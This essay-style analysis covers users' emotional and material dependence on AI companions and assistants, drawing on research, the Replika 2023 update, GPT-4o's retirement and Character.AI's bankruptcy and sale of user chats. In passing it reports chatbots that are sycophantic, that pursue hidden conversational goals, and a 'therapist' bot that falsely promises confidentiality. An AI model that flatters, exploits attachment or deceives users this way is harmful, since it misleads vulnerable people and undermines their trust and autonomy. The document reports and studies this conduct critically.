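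OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of its weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looks for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. It warns that its estimates may change substantially. Because these cases are so rare, a detector sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag people who have no problem.

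OpenAI also tests how its models reply to users who show these signs. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders judged that an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August 2025 version. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 97% score is better evidence of compliance with OpenAI's rules than of expert approval. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult emotional reliance cases involving users under 18.

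OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for replies that break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Scores on this test don't show whether users became less dependent. Someone could receive only acceptable replies and still become dependent, because the assistant is patient and available at any hour.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked instead at what users write. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings, which can be healthy. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance, then looked for them in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that consisted only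 of role-play.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 60.7% of the messages with such behaviour. The researchers could link harm to the relationship in 10.5% of histories.

The most common behaviour among these users was treating the AI as a genuine companion. In one example, a user asked it for a story about its life as a spy. Behaviour nearer the far end of the chapter's spectrum was rare. Five histories included claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, and one showed a user compulsively returning to it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that almost two-thirds of them relied on AI too much. The link between emotional dependence and harm is also partly a matter of definition, because the list of harms includes dependency, which was the harm that most often accompanied emotional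 dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether openly available language models could detect the behaviours automatically. The models did well enough on 12 of the 14. They missed every example of compulsive return and of users saying that they no longer needed to talk to other people, probably because there were only six examples of the two combined. Both matter a great deal to the chapter's concern about dependence. The test sets also contained far more positive examples than ordinary conversations would, so a detector in real use could raise many more false alarms.

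A developer could use such detectors to respond gradually. For instance, if a user keeps asking the assistant to judge their relationships, the assistant could ask what they think before giving an opinion. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive measures need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic step. They also point out that this monitoring requires a company to analyse very intimate conversations over a long period. The company could use that information to keep people engaged as well as to protect them, so it should be allowed to use it only for protection.

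### Attachment, addiction and the chapter's looser definition

A 2026 *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies argues that nobody has shown these bonds to be true attachment or addiction. The measurements above lend this objection some support. Fang and colleagues' participants mostly scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, and Nguyen and colleagues say that chat histories can't reveal a user's underlying psychological state. They also warn against treating close relationships with AI as a disorder, particularly for people who have little other support.

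The chapter's argument requires only that some people find an assistant hard to leave and that someone could take advantage of this. The woman who nearly kept Replika because of a farewell message fits that description whether or not a psychologist would call her attached or addicted.

The looser definition, however, gives developers no threshold. Parting from a good friend is also hard, and people don't consider that a defect in the friendship. Difficulty leaving becomes a problem when it stops people from deciding freely or when someone exploits it. Developers can test for exploitation directly by checking how an assistant responds when users say goodbye, try to cancel or mention a new partner. Such tests would miss people who become dependent on an assistant that doesn't exploit them, so developers would still need to ask users how they are doing.

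### The therapist's friendly distance

To reduce dependence, Manzini and colleagues suggest learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with steps to keep an emotional distance. A therapist can listen warmly to a client's troubles without saying they missed the client all week. Chen and Hiniker similarly advise that a companion should accept the end of a relationship gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it.

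OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AI than to real people. The reply explains that the model is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace them, and then includes a question about what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question, and the answer could help the user. But the question also keeps the conversation going, and constant follow-up questions were among the habits that Chen and Hiniker's participants described. Because an assistant has no appointment that ends after an hour, it needs some other way to let the conversation stop.

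### Consent over time

Even a user who reads the terms of service before accepting them can't know how a general assistant will fit into their life two years later, or how it might change what they want. Manzini and colleagues therefore call for research into ways of respecting users' autonomy throughout the relationship without exhausting them with requests for consent. They leave open what users need to know in advance, how consent should differ between groups, and what, if anything, a standard consent process cannot or should not cover.

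The chapter suggests shared decision-making, a model from medicine, as one way forward. The doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes knowledge of their own goals and circumstances, and they decide together. An assistant using this model would give users ways to correct its decisions as it works. For example, if someone had begun to confide in it every night, it could point this out and ask whether they wanted to continue, instead of silently encouraging or restricting the habit.

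The model works less well once a user is dependent. A person who can't face losing an assistant is in a poor position to refuse new terms, however clearly the company explains them. Developers should therefore offer important choices before an attachment forms, and keep it easy to leave afterwards.

Telling people more about an assistant's aims can also have mixed effects. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that followed conversational goals they did not know about. When the researchers revealed the goals in interviews afterwards, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend transparency on demand, which lets users learn a chatbot's goals when they want to. That would suit people who enjoy the illusion without depending on it. Dependent users may prefer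 not to ask, so a developer would still have to tell them, unprompted, anything that bears on a decision to pay, share private information or keep using the chatbot.

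## Protecting dependent users when a service changes or closes

Leaving an assistant can also be hard for practical reasons. Manzini and colleagues call this material dependence. Their example is a visually impaired person who uses an assistant to get around a city. The person doesn't register for a healthcare programme that offers the same help because they expect the assistant to keep providing it. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, the person may have to apply to the programme, wait and learn a new way of getting around, and may be unable to travel alone in the meantime.

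The user in this example made a sensible choice, and the developer may not know that anyone turned down other help, so neither has necessarily acted badly. Manzini and colleagues object only if the developer has made no commitment to match the user's reliance. In their revised paper, they add a reason why users expect such a commitment. A friendly manner can lead people to assume that an assistant is on their side, and a service that adapts to them can make them expect loyalty from the company too.

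### What developers owe to dependent users

The philosopher Seth Lazar describes one form of "power over" people as the ability to make decisions that affect their interests or choices "without facing comparably adverse consequences". If a company closes a navigation assistant, a user may lose their independence, while the company loses some revenue. The company can have this power without wanting it, and may use it only because the product loses money or the law has changed.

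The argument that a developer owes more than an ordinary seller rests on the value of care as well as on power. Power alone doesn't explain the difference, because a supermarket that closes the only shop in a village also has power over its customers. The value of care makes people who meet others' needs responsible for doing it well. Private companies' fiduciary duties (duties to put someone else's interests first) are largely to shareholders, but Manzini and colleagues argue that developers plausibly owe users more when an assistant supports essential daily tasks, such as a disabled person's independent living, or core needs such as love and companionship.

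A company that advertises its product as a friend or as an aid for disabled people invites users to rely on it, so it has a weak defense if it says that it only offered a product and users chose to rely on it. That defense is stronger when people use a general assistant for something its developer never suggested, but it fails once the developer learns that many people depend on the assistant in this way.

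Doctors and therapists have a duty of care because they work with vulnerable people. Manzini and colleagues argue that the moral reasons behind such professional norms plausibly apply to AI developers too, if people come to depend on assistants in several areas of life, including for needs essential to a happy and productive existence. They do not argue that the same framework of responsibilities applies directly to developers. A therapist who abandons a client may have to answer to a professional body, but developers have no equivalent body to enforce such a duty.

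The authors derive three duties from this argument:

- take responsibility for users' needs, which at the very least means reducing the harm if the service has to end;
- learn what users need by involving them in design;
- have the competence to meet those needs, for example by working with experts, or else not build products meant to meet them.

The duty of competence may be the most demanding because it can rule out a product. The original chapter mentions mental health as a field where this duty is especially important.

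### Replika's update in 2023

In February 2023, Italy's Data Protection Authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika users in Italy. The regulator objected that Luka had no measures to check users' ages. It also found that Replika could give replies that conflicted with the "enhanced safeguards" that Italian law guarantees to children and vulnerable people.

Luka then abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some experienced it as a romantic rejection, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). Other users felt they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy and will never be the same". One wrote that Replikas are not "trivial fungible goods", because the company designed them to be friends and to meet particular emotional needs. After a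 long investigation, Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025. The app is still unavailable there because of the ban.

The regulator had good reason to protect children. The duty of care concerns how Luka made the change, and did not require it to keep the feature. The order covered users in Italy, so it did not in itself require Luka to change the companions of adults elsewhere overnight. Luka could have warned those subscribers and explained what would be different.

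Replika stayed open and users kept their accounts and companions, but the companions no longer behaved as they had. The original chapter discusses what happens when developers "discontinue the technology". In the revision, Manzini and colleagues add "or some of its core features", which fits this case better.

### Whether the two kinds of dependence can be separated

Manzini and colleagues discuss Replika under material dependence because companionship is a core human need, although its users' loss was emotional. This fits poorly with their own definition, which requires leaving to be materially costly as well as emotionally difficult, since a paying Replika user who left would have saved money.

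In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) conclude that companies' control over prices, memory and models can turn emotional attachment to a chatbot into technical and economic dependence. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, using a language model to select posts that people aged 13 to 17 had probably written. One person kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters, and a third built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool because they couldn't stand waiting for the service to return.

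It is unclear from the posts how often this happens, and the researchers could not verify anyone's age. Money also plays a different part here than in the navigation example, where the visually impaired user would face practical costs after losing the assistant. These users paid or worked to avoid losing a companion, and attachment was still what made leaving hard.

The two kinds of dependence therefore overlap but call for different remedies. A support programme could replace the navigation assistant, but a companion may have no substitute. One person in the study said they could recreate their character on another service, but it would not feel like the same companion. A developer closing either kind of service should help users find another one, and a developer closing a companion app also has to help people cope with a loss.

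The chapter's list of risks links emotional dependence to exploitation and material dependence to neglect, but users with either kind of dependence can be exploited or neglected. For example, a company could exploit blind users' material dependence on a navigation assistant by raising its price once they had no alternative. Luka's sudden change to Replika looks more like neglect of emotionally dependent users. Replika therefore does belong under the value of care, but because of how Luka treated its users, not because their dependence was material.

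### How users react to updates

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied such reactions in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update removed erotic roleplay. ChatGPT's was the move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less sycophantic. The researchers classified each post by tone and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health. Boles reports the shares of negative posts, from which the rises can be calculated.

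| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | 25 percentage points | 192% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | 13 percentage points | 65% |

The negative share nearly tripled on the Replika forum and rose by about two-thirds on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, roughly 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

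These are shares of posts, not of users. Upset people have more reason to write, so the negative share could triple even if most users hardly noticed the change. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be heavy users, and De Freitas expects them to react more extremely than the average person. A word such as "depressed" in a post doesn't establish that someone was clinically depressed. The study is good evidence that some people experience an update as the loss of a relationship, but it can't show how many do or how long their distress lasts.

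The comparison also can't settle whether warning people helps. Luka's change was abrupt, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. That notice could explain the smaller rise after OpenAI's change, but so could the fact that Replika is explicitly a product for intimate relationships. Users who knew a new model was coming also didn't necessarily know that the old one would disappear.

### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

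When GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI removed most users' access to the previous model, GPT-4o. After some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI would consider how many people were using the model when deciding when to retire it. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave 13 February 2026 as the date of GPT-4o's final shutdown.

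Bringing the model back gave paying users more time, and OpenAI gave a date for the final retirement. But OpenAI learned what users needed only after taking the model away, whereas the chapter recommends that developers find out beforehand. The number of users is also a poor guide to the harm of retiring a model, because if most people move to a newer one, the few who remain may be unusually dependent.

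Three days before the shutdown date, Fortune described users trying to build their own version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programmers connect their software to the company's models. These versions would still depend on a service that OpenAI controlled. Other users try to steer a changed chatbot back to its old behaviour. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people who write instructions for how their companion should behave to preserve the relationship.

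The case also brings two of the chapter's values into conflict. A less sycophantic model should be better for users' growth, but some users mourned the warmth that OpenAI had reduced. Care allows a developer to remove a harmful trait that users have become attached to, but requires it to expect their distress and make the change less sudden.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The platform had about 12 million monthly users, who spent about two hours a day on it, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The chief executive blamed high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits.

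In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would wind down the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running. It linked to a page of support resources and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Subscriptions continued as before, and the company said it intended to tell subscribers in advance about changes to paid features.

Character.AI's users had several weeks to save their conversations and prepare for a possible closure, whereas Replika's users had no warning. But a link to support resources is modest help, and the announcement did not explain what a wind-down would involve or how long it would take.

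*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The buyer plans to keep the platform running. Disney separately won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Both deals still needed court approval in early December, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

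The buyer would also receive users' chats. Character.AI says accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so people can continue without interruption, and it denies that this is a sale to a data broker. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the original $10 million bid, which set no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the data came from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company reveal who was behind the bid, and that the company named the investment firm Octave Advisors.

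Under the deal announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18. This meets part of the states' objection, but the attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors. An exclusion based on a user's current age would seem to miss a 19-year-old's chats from three years earlier, and it could also miss children who gave a false age. For adults, the company has announced only that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a binding limit on what it may do with the chats.

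Moving dependent users' chats to the buyer as part of the sale would keep the companion's history intact, but it would also give intimate information to a company they did not choose. Some had reason to expect secrecy. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when consumer groups tested the platform, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The fairest arrangement would let each person choose before the sale closes whether their chats should move. If someone did not respond, the company could use their chats only to run the service.

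Character.AI did worse on competence. Children told its "therapist" and "physician" chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A company without the expertise to handle such conversations should have worked with people who had it, or kept its characters out of those roles. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), but by then families had accused it of contributing to their children's suicides and self-harm. Lawsuits over safety then helped push the company into bankruptcy, which put the service at risk for everyone else who relied on it.

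### What a developer can promise

Under the chapter's final recommendation, developers may end a service, but they must take appropriate steps to reduce the harm. Similarly, a doctor may retire but should tell patients in good time and help them find another doctor. Some of the chapter's wording is broader and mentions duties to "sustain and maintain" the functions that dependent users need. No company can promise to do this for ever, because businesses fail, laws change, and an old model may be too unsafe or too expensive to keep.

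Bankruptcy is a harder case because a company that has run out of money can't pay to close its service carefully. It also has to raise money for its creditors, and users' data may be one of its few remaining assets. Developers should therefore plan for closure while they can still afford it, for example by setting money aside and deciding in advance what will happen to users' data. This would raise costs and might discourage a small company from making a navigation aid at all, which would leave blind people worse off. How much developers owe users should depend on what those users stand to lose, so a short email could be enough when closing a recipe assistant but not an assistant that someone needs in order to leave the house.

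Developers should give people enough notice to replace what they are losing. If a support programme takes three months to admit someone, two weeks' notice is of little use. Developers can also, with little effort, warn users at the start that the service may end, so they should not give up other help because of it.

Data export works best for material dependence. Saved routes, contacts and preferences could make another navigation assistant useful on the first day. Data export also reduces the developer's power, because users who can easily take their data elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave if they are treated badly. Exported chats are less useful to someone who has lost a companion, because the companion's personality also depends on the model. Namvarpour and colleagues want researchers to test whether people can move their companion's memories to another model without losing its identity.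 They warn that greater ownership might strengthen an attachment or make a loss feel more personal.

People may need help with leaving as well as the technical means to do it. For the visually impaired user, the assistant could simply fill in the application for the support programme before the assistant shuts down. Companion users may want to end the relationship in their own way. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users pause a companion without deleting anything, reset only part of its memory, or choose what to transfer to another model. Nobody yet knows how well these measures would work. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. They found that people's reactions depend partly on how human the companion seems to them and how final they think the loss is.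 Developers should therefore say clearly whether a companion is coming back, since someone who expects it to return may delay seeking other support.
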